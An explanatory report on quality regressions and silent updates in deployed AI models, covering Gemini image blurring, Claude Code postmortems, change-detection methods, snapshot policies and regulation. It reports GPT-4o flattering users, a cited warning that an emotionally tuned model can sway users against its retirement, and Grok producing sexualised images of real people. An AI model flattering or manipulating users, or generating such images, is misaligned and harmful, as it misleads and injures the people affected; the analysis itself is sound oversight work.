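Some forum users confidently gave wrong explanations. In *[URGENT ERROR] Gemini API image outputs suddenly became blurry*, one user blamed hidden safety filters for the blur and advised customers to turn their safety settings down or off. But another user in the thread had already found that the same prompt gave a sharp picture at 1K and a blurry one at 2K and 4K. A filter reacting to the prompt would not explain that difference. Customers who followed the advice would have weakened their safeguards without fixing the fault.

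Other details are less certain. One user in *Intermittent Blurry Image Generations with Nano Banana Using Identical Prompts* said the share of blurred pictures rose from 10–20% to 100% within hours. Another guessed that a faulty update was spreading from server to server, which would fit that rise but is unconfirmed. Most users reported that 1K pictures were fine, but one in the same thread said the model had begun to invent details and alter objects at 1K too. That could have been the same fault, a different one, or ordinary variation that the user noticed because they were looking for problems.

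The incident isn't evidence of whether Google's training methods work. If the previews were correct, the model had drawn what users asked for and a later step blurred the large files. But a user who sees only the blurred file can't tell this from the result of bad training.

### Measuring sharpness in 579 pictures

The customer who reported Google's notice suspected that some of the damage remained. The customer used Nano Banana Pro at 2K to make technical line drawings of glasses, and a reviewer judged 71 pictures from 23 June to 5 August to be blurry or short of detail. The customer gave no comparable count from before the incident, so this figure alone doesn't show a change.

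The customer also measured the sharpness of 579 pictures from before and after the incident, using a method called the variance of the Laplacian. For each pixel, a program adds the brightness of the four neighbouring pixels and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness:

L = left + right + above + below − 4 · centre

L is zero in an area of even brightness and far from zero at a sharp edge. The program then calculates the variance of L across the picture. Suppose a vertical edge jumps from a brightness of 0 to 100. The pixels on either side have L values of 100 and −100. If blurring spreads the jump over four equal steps, the values at its two ends are 25 and −25, and those between are 0. Because variance is calculated from squared values, the blurred edge adds about a sixteenth as much to the score.

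Most views of the glasses showed no significant change after the incident. In the three-quarter view, the median score fell about 19%, from 637 to 517, based on 23 pictures from before the incident and 63 from after.

These results are good evidence that June's severe blurring did not continue in most pictures, because it would have lowered the scores for every view. They are much weaker evidence of lasting damage to the three-quarter view, because the customer gives no margin of error, the earlier group is small, and one of the several views tested could differ by chance.

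The score also depends on what is in the picture. A drawing of plain frames has fewer edges than one of ornate frames, so a change in the products could lower the median even if no drawing were blurred. The median would also hardly move if one picture in ten were badly blurred and the rest were unchanged, so a stable median doesn't rule out the problem the reviewer noticed.

APIYI's *Nano Banana Pro / 2 redirected to the GA versions* (2026) says that Google also planned to shut down the preview versions of both models at about the same time, around 25 June, and move customers to the final versions. APIYI says the preview and final versions are identical in quality but reports no test. If the customer also switched versions that week, a comparison of output from before and after the incident would include the effect of the switch.

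A better test would rerun the prompts and reference pictures saved from before the incident and generate many pictures for each. The customer could also score pictures known to be blurred, to learn how a real fault scores, and compare the share of very low scores in each period.

### Complaints without a baseline

By August 2026, Reddit users were saying that Nano Banana 2 had become much worse, and one suspected that Google had lowered its quality on purpose. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* describes a small test of this claim, in which the author gave Gemini and ChatGPT the same prompts for a dragon overhead, a middle-aged couple in a café and a full English breakfast. He preferred ChatGPT's dragon and couple but found it harder to choose between the breakfasts. He concluded that ChatGPT had probably improved while Nano Banana 2 had stayed about the same.

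That is plausible, but the test can't show it, because it compares two products in the same month. Showing a decline requires pictures from the same product at two different times. The author also knew which product had made each picture, and he used only three prompts.

Google had announced no update to Nano Banana 2 since February, but it had changed the text model in the Gemini app in July. TechRadar suggests that the new text model could have altered the pictures by interpreting prompts differently, without any change to the image model. The July change couldn't explain the complaints that dated back to May. The June fault, which the article doesn't mention, might account for some of the later ones.

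A dispute about OpenAI's GPT Image 2 began with somewhat better evidence. In *Drastically worse GPT Image 2 quality over the last 24 hours*, shmitterwink, who had made hundreds of pictures for a storyboard app from a fixed set of prompts, reported a sudden increase in extra limbs and unnatural faces. Others agreed that pictures had got worse, but one dated the decline to a month earlier. Some users said they now needed the medium quality setting to match what the low setting used to produce.

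One person sensibly suggested comparing the same prompts at both settings before assuming a permanent change. Others were certain that OpenAI was serving a compressed model to save computing power, but gave no evidence. A change to the low setting or a serving fault would fit several of the reports, but neither would prove that OpenAI had acted deliberately.

Developers should still take complaints like these seriously. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's users correctly reported a decline before the company's own tests could confirm it.

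### Three changes that looked like one decline

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product. These changes did not affect Anthropic's API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers, because long reasoning had sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and the company misjudged which users would prefer. It added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on the new default. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

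On 26 March, a second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session faster and cheaper to resume, but the program deleted it again at every later turn. The model repeated itself and made odd choices because it had no record of its reasons. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

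The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

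A drop that small is hard to detect. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a developer must run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, assuming independent results. Anthropic doesn't name the test or say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points, so outsiders can't judge how much users would have noticed. It says the instruction hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt.

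The three changes reached different users at different times, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. One user could therefore have seen Claude Code get worse, recover and get worse again, while another saw no problem. Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

The deletion bug was especially hard to reproduce because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers complicated the search, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, automated tests and use by staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic's automated reviewer later found the bug when it ran on Opus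 4.7 and was given enough surrounding code, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6.

Outside evidence broadly supports Anthropic's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the model had gone from researching a problem first to editing sooner. That change is consistent with lower effort and lost reasoning, although changes in the work people gave the model could also affect such logs. InfoQ also reports one user's claim that the instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The user's workaround targeted five suspected faults at once, so its apparent success doesn't show that those instructions caused the problem.

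Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, have more staff use the exact public version, and use a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce the model's abilities.

### Serving faults that came and went

In an earlier case, Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three overlapping server faults (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

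The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

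A second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made the program drop the most likely next word fragment. Two parts of the program had been calculating probabilities at different precisions, so they could rank different fragments as most likely. Anthropic had added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast method for finding the most likely fragments. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together.

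The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often reaches a good final answer despite a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

Even after engineers found a fault, they didn't know its full extent. They reversed the change behind the third fault for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but the incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), didn't add Opus 3 until 12 September. Anthropic also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

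### New instructions, rollback and retraining

The table gives the time from the start of each fault until the repair was complete. The Bing figure instead starts at Microsoft's announcement of the update and uses Microsoft's forecast of when the repair would be complete.

| Fault | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's blurred pictures | Configuration fix | 15 hours |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | New instructions, then rollback | 3 days, then 5 days |
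| Claude Code's instruction to be brief | Instruction withdrawn | 4 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Code fix | 15 days |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | Old default restored | 34 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Routing fix | 42 days on Anthropic's own platform |
| Worse pictures in Bing | Rollback | about 5–6 weeks |

Developers spent much of this time noticing the fault and finding its cause. Anthropic took 34 days to decide to restore Claude Code's default effort, although doing so only required changing a setting. The routing fault had lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took another 12 days to reach all of its own platform.

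New instructions are usually the fastest repair for bad behaviour, because the developer can add them to each request without replacing the model. On a Friday, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. This reduced much of the harm but left the same weights in use. New instructions can also cause regressions, as happened when Anthropic tried to make Claude briefer.

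A rollback returns users to an earlier version. This removes the fault if the new version caused it, but also undoes the update's improvements. OpenAI began its rollback on Monday and deliberately spread it over around 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Microsoft's rollback of Bing's image model was far slower. In the statement reported by Windows Latest, Jordi Ribas called the deployment process "very slow", and his forecast implied that the rollback would take at least three to four weeks from start to finish.

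Microsoft didn't explain the delay, but going back to an old model can be slow for several reasons. Each server has to load the old weights, and engineers need to check that the old version still works with the current software. If they move users gradually, they need enough processors to run both versions. They may also have to revert a prompt rewriter or filter fitted to the new model. Bing may also have needed more processors, because Microsoft had promised that the new model would be twice as fast. If that speed came from using less computing per picture, serving everyone with the old model would take about twice as many processors.

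Rolling back a model doesn't fix a regression that the weights didn't cause. Returning to an older Claude model would not have corrected the routing of requests, and retraining Nano Banana would not have repaired a bad configuration. So it is worth quickly comparing routes and settings before starting expensive work such as retraining.

Retraining is the slowest of these repairs, but it can change the learned behaviour while keeping the update's other improvements. After the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it planned to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. The developer has to find the examples or rewards that caused the behaviour, train a new version and test it again, and the new training can have side effects. If the unwanted behaviour has already entered the data for the next model, as OpenAI's goblins did, the developer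 has to clean that data too.

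## What users can rely on when models change

A developer can roll back an update that goes wrong, but customers usually have to work with whichever version the developer serves. They may trust that version to be good on average and to behave tomorrow as it did today. An update can produce a model that is good on average but no longer behaves as they expected.

In an invented example, an illustrator is making 40 pictures of one character for a children's book. She can use 70% of the current model's attempts, so she expects to need about 57. After she has finished 30 pictures, the developer releases a version that succeeds in 90% of attempts but gives the character a slightly different face. The face has to match throughout the book, so she has to redo all 40 pictures, which takes about 44 attempts. If the face didn't matter, she could finish the last 10 pictures in about 11 attempts instead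 of 14. The same update would be an improvement for someone making a single birthday card.

A game developer describes a similar problem in *Gpt-image-1 deprecation may break the visual identity of my game project*, a post on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI was retiring the model used to make the game's monster cards. The developer feared having to regenerate every card so that old and new monsters would match, and then doing it again when OpenAI retired the next model.

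### How updates affect people who know a model's errors

People who use a model for a long time learn where it fails and work around it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what an update does to this knowledge. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Marvin was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead work out the correct answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting also earned nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, which might be, for example, all blue squares.

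After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and their results improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than workers would have done without the update.

The payments help explain why. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that is a gain of 15 cents, which is less than the 16 cents a worker loses by wrongly trusting Marvin once.

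Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The compatibility score is 1 minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it. To test ordinary updates, the researchers trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, with the lowest for a program that predicted deaths in hospital. Its updated version was better overall but got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right.

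Marvin's errors were unusually easy to learn in the game because they followed a simple rule and workers saw the result at once. The experiment also applies less directly to illustrators than to people who take advice from a model and can't easily check it. An illustrator can see most faults in a picture, so when a model changes, she is more likely to find that her carefully worded prompts no longer work than to accept a bad result.

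The harm from an update may be temporary. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), people's joint performance with a system drops after an update and eventually returns to its earlier level, though recovery may take longer if they don't understand what changed. Users may also fail to notice a decline. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites experiments in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and evidence that just telling users about an update can help repair their trust after a failure.

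### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the old model for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first removal of GPT-4o through 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and categorised every post. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and 27% described an attachment to it, often as a friend. These figures include the 6% that described both.

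Lai also asked whether losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 16 used the language of rights. The link may be partly built into the measure, because complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

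For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way the model answered, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Each post could count towards two reasons.

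Both studies selected posts by a protest hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts. The posts show why the protesters objected, but can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

Some users had also lost some control over which model answered them while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

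### Snapshots and retirement notices

Customers who use the models through OpenAI's developer interface get firmer promises. OpenAI's documentation lists dated snapshots of its image models, such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. The company promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model and at least six for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. A model with "preview" in its name may be retired with only two weeks' notice. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and their software can look up the shutdown date.

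Even so, an image snapshot may last less than a year. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-image-1.5, a snapshot from December 2025, on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an older copy of the same documentation, recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement. On 10 November, OpenAI announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down on 10 February 2027. Images 2.6 had been released six days before that announcement, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*. A customer who switched to gpt-image-2 in June would therefore have had about eight months before needing to switch again.

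Users can't be certain of getting the promised notice either. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o snapshots, which appears to fall short of the six months it promises for generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason in its documentation. A thread on its developer forum contains a complaint that the shutdown came "without required notice".

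Customers also need to check that a model's name refers to a fixed version. OpenAI's release notes for 7 October describe an update to the "chat-latest snapshot", but this name refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. Such a change can greatly affect results. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same scientific prediction tasks for 18 months, and one model's error changed sharply within a day, on 20 November 2024, when OpenAI changed the service behind it. Sometimes no fixed version exists. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a dated snapshot of GPT-4o's later version, so customers who preferred it couldn't keep it.

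Customers can use a status notice, such as Google's notice about the blurred pictures of June 2026, to learn when to stop and wait, but it doesn't help them judge whether an update has changed a style. Users who download an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, can keep the same weights indefinitely, so they don't depend on a provider's notices.

### What a snapshot doesn't fix

A snapshot fixes the model, but the developer can still change the prompt rewriter, the filters and the serving settings around it. *Silent Updates* (2026) therefore defines a silent update as any undisclosed change that materially affects how the system behaves for users, so an unannounced change to a safety filter counts even if the weights stay the same. For the illustrator, a new rewriter that adds "freckles" to every description of a child could do as much damage as a new model.

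Even the same weights and prompt may not reproduce a picture exactly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports tests of six image models with the same prompt and seed, the number that determines the random choices in generation. Processing several requests together changed nearly every picture, and using a different graphics processor could change all of them. Lower numerical precision often increased the differences and sometimes made the pictures visibly worse. With all settings kept the same, the pictures were identical.

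Customers of an online service usually can't see or control how it groups requests or which processor it uses. Even an unchanged snapshot may therefore produce different pictures for repeated requests, so a useful test has to compare the range of pictures the model makes.

### Detecting an unannounced change

Suppose the illustrator's character has a scar on his left cheek. She saved 20 pictures of him in March, and in June she makes 20 more with the same prompt and settings. A friend who doesn't know the dates finds the scar in the right place in 18 of the March pictures and 11 of the June ones. If nothing has changed, the dates should make no difference. To test this, she shuffles the dates among the 40 pictures many times and counts how often the gap is at least this large. That happens about 3% of the time, so a real change is the more likely explanation.

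She should choose the feature before she looks at the new pictures, because if she compares enough features, one will probably differ by chance. She would also need far more pictures to detect a small change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 200 from each date.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the same idea for text models, but compare whole answers instead of one feature:

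distance = similarity within the old sample + similarity within the new sample − 2 · similarity between the samples

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Their best measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers match. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new answer should be about as similar as two old ones, so the distance should be close to zero.

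The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model when it used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each version, with the false alarm rate limited to 5%. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia passages, which is further evidence that training on one subject affects a model's output on others.

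In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse, and the researchers left image models to future work.

Newer methods make frequent checks of text models much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimates that its method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier statistical test. The study checked 189 services every hour for more than four months, but the method works only on services that return the probabilities of possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so a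 slight change in the model alters which one it outputs. Neither method works on a service that returns only pictures.

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, tested a way to detect changes to an image generator. They trained a network on 100,000 pictures from one generator to recognise the faint pixel patterns that generator leaves. They used another 10,000 to set a threshold at which about 1% of pictures from the unchanged generator would raise a false alarm. The table shows how often the method detected a change from a single picture.

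| Change | Detected |
|---|---|
| One Stable Diffusion version replaced by another, on average | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 replaced by 1.5 | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with mildly compressed weights | 86.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with heavily compressed weights | 98.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 10 denoising steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 5 denoising steps instead of 20 | 98.3% |

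A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high for regular use. If the illustrator tested each of her 40 pictures separately, she would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm from an unchanged model, assuming independent results. When Yao and Juarez allowed only 0.1% false alarms, averaging over five pictures raised the detection rate for replaced Stable Diffusion versions to 98.3%, from 62.4% with one picture.

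The method suits an auditor better than an illustrator. Even at an assumed price of one cent each, the 110,000 pictures would cost the illustrator $1,100, and she would have to collect them before the change. Yao and Juarez didn't test commercial services, prompt rewriting or safety filters. Because the method relies on traces of the generator, it could well miss a new prompt rewriter that gives the character freckles.

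In *VerifyPrompt*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address the narrower problem of whether a reseller provides the image model it advertises. They search for a prompt that makes only that model draw the wrong thing, and report more than 90% accuracy.

### Frequent updates or stable versions

A version that never changes keeps its faults. If OpenAI had let users stay on the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025, anyone who stayed would have missed the repair that began within three days. The later campaign to keep GPT-4o raises a similar problem. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. This is a reason for caution about the demands of people who were attached to the model, but a much weaker reply to people who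 had built their work around it.

Quick updates make most sense for faults that endanger people, because waiting is likely to do more harm than the disruption of learning a new version. They make much less sense for changes of taste, such as brighter colours. A developer can sometimes update a safety filter at once and let customers decide when to change models. But a stricter filter can also block legitimate work, as Bing's anime users complained, and a filter can't catch every fault in the weights.

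Offering the old and new versions together for a time gives users some of both benefits. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about model releases, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. The developer has to pay for both versions and maintain safeguards for each. A few months of overlap may be enough for work with a clear end, such as a book of 40 pictures. The game developer, who will need new monsters for years, would need a much longer commitment.

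### Checks a dependent user can make

Before starting a long project, a user can choose a dated model snapshot and check whether it has a shutdown date. They can then save their most important prompts and reference pictures, preferably outside the provider's tools. OpenAI, for example, scheduled both its stored-prompt feature and its testing dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026.

The illustrator might save five prompts, covering the character's face, profile, full figure, usual clothes and a scene with other people. Twenty pictures from each prompt would give her 100 to compare with later ones. She should keep the failures too, because saving only her favourites would make any later sample look worse by comparison.

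She also needs to record the date, exact model name, picture size, quality setting and access route, and the rewritten prompt if the service shows it. Someone who runs an open-weight model should also record the seed, the number of pictures processed together, the numerical precision and the graphics processor.

She can rerun the set every month and whenever the provider announces a change. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement, and compare the results, before switching. This is possible only while the old model still works, so the comparison should start when the notice arrives.

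A fallback also needs testing in advance. The illustrator can try her five prompts on a second provider's model or on an open-weight one to see how much correction the character would need. She can also make rough versions of all 40 pictures while her snapshot is still available, and finish them by hand if the model changes.

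## What regulators and auditors can check when a model changes

An auditor can test only the current version of a model, and the results may no longer hold once the developer fine-tunes it, edits its instructions or loosens a filter. Nobody could repeat a full audit after every edit, so a law has to specify which changes require a new check. Lawmakers have tried several triggers, including the amount of computing a change uses, the developer's own judgement that a change is substantial, and a fixed interval of a year.

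### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, includes a commitment to keep the documentation up to date (European Commission, 2025). Companies should therefore update the documentation when they change a model, but this commitment doesn't require them to test the model again.

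The Act is stricter about models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a separate safety chapter for their providers. A company that signs the chapter must submit a Model Report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report covers the model's risks, behaviour and safeguards, along with any outside evaluations. Safeguards include filters, so a developer who loosened one might have to revise the report even if the model's weights stayed the same.

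This trigger works only if the developer notices that the risk has changed. OpenAI's test results looked good for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, so a duty to revise a report when risks change would probably have made no difference until users complained.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines also treat any later training by the original provider, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life cycle, so it never creates a new model. The provider therefore keeps its duties through every update, but an update doesn't automatically restart the process for a new model, however much it changes the behaviour.

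The guidelines set a different rule for anyone who modifies another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a slightly looser rule, in which regulators judge each case by how much the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed. Under that rule, the one-third figure only creates a presumption, so a smaller modification could still count.

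A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### A fine-tune two million times below the threshold

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a text model is

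operations ≈ 6 · weights · tokens

A hypothetical model has 100 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 4 × 10²⁴. Another company fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training on those 3 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is about 2.2 million times higher. The company would need roughly 13 billion examples of the same length to reach it.

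Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which is far below the threshold, was enough to make GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A thousand steps of fine-tuning, also far below the threshold, can restore an image model's ability to depict a celebrity who had been erased from it. Changing a system prompt or switching off a filter requires no training.

If a modifier does not know how much computing the original developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The lower threshold is more than 18,000 times the computing used for the invented fine-tune.

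The Commission deliberately set the threshold high because it did not want everyone who adapts a model to take on a provider's duties. It expected few current modifications to qualify. Training compute is also fairly easy to calculate before training starts, while a change in behaviour only becomes apparent afterwards, if anyone tests for it. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to produce the documentation, but a very poor way to decide which changes need testing.

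### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has a trigger more closely tied to a model's behaviour. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer of frontier models, those trained with the most computing, must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Its report must include the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

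Much depends on what "substantially modified" means. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. Developers therefore have a good deal of discretion, but outsiders can compare the stated standard with what the company does. A developer that counts any measurable weakening of refusals as substantial would struggle to defend an undisclosed update that measurably weakened them.

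Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

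| Law | Takes effect | When a check is due | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | On deploying a new or substantially modified model | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | On deploying a new or substantially modified model | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Every year | An independent auditor |

An annual audit doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of its own changes, but it can miss versions released between visits. OpenAI released three versions of its image model between April and November 2026, and a yearly audit could have missed two of them while they were current. The Illinois audit checks whether the company did what the law requires. It may reveal that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it doesn't test every version. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a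 first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

The three laws do little about the regressions that users of image generators are likely to meet. The frameworks in California and New York deal with "catastrophic risk", a term for disasters such as mass casualties. It probably doesn't cover a model that starts to distort hands or undress people in photographs.

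A separate, broader California law, summarised in *SB 53*, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation about their training data each time they release a substantial modification. An auditor could learn from this documentation that an image model has new training data, but not how its pictures have changed.

### Grok's edited photographs

The clearest test so far of oversight for a deployed image model came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late 2025, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to remove the people's clothes. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in such pictures to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. It cites an estimate by the New York Times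 and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days, or about 140 a minute.

According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, at least 23,000 of the pictures showed child sexual abuse.

The problem may have begun before Musk's post. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53%. Most of that week came before the flood, though a large share of the pictures could date from the week's last two days. The group used Google's Gemini to estimate ages, so its finding that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger is approximate.

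It's unclear whether this was a regression. Vergnolle writes that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built". If xAI removed a working safeguard, comparing the old and new versions would have revealed the loss. If it never built one, both versions would have failed, and only a test designed for this harm would have revealed the problem. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

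X restricted the feature on 8 January. A week later, according to the British online safety regulator Ofcom (2026), X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters then tested Grok and found that the restrictions did not always work, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. A company's announcement of a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair works.

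### What British and EU regulators did

Britain and the EU already had rules that suited the case. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service, as Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess a new function before deploying it if the function could critically affect the platform's risks. Because these rules concern the service people use, they can apply when a company connects an existing image model to a social network, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

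But a trigger has little effect if the company ignores it and nobody checks in time. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the EU law. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her full study is not yet published, and the Commission has not ruled on the question.

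Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers pictures that users share with each other on X, but generally not pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. If those pictures are pornographic, the Act only requires the provider to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, even though the same model could produce the same pictures there as on X.

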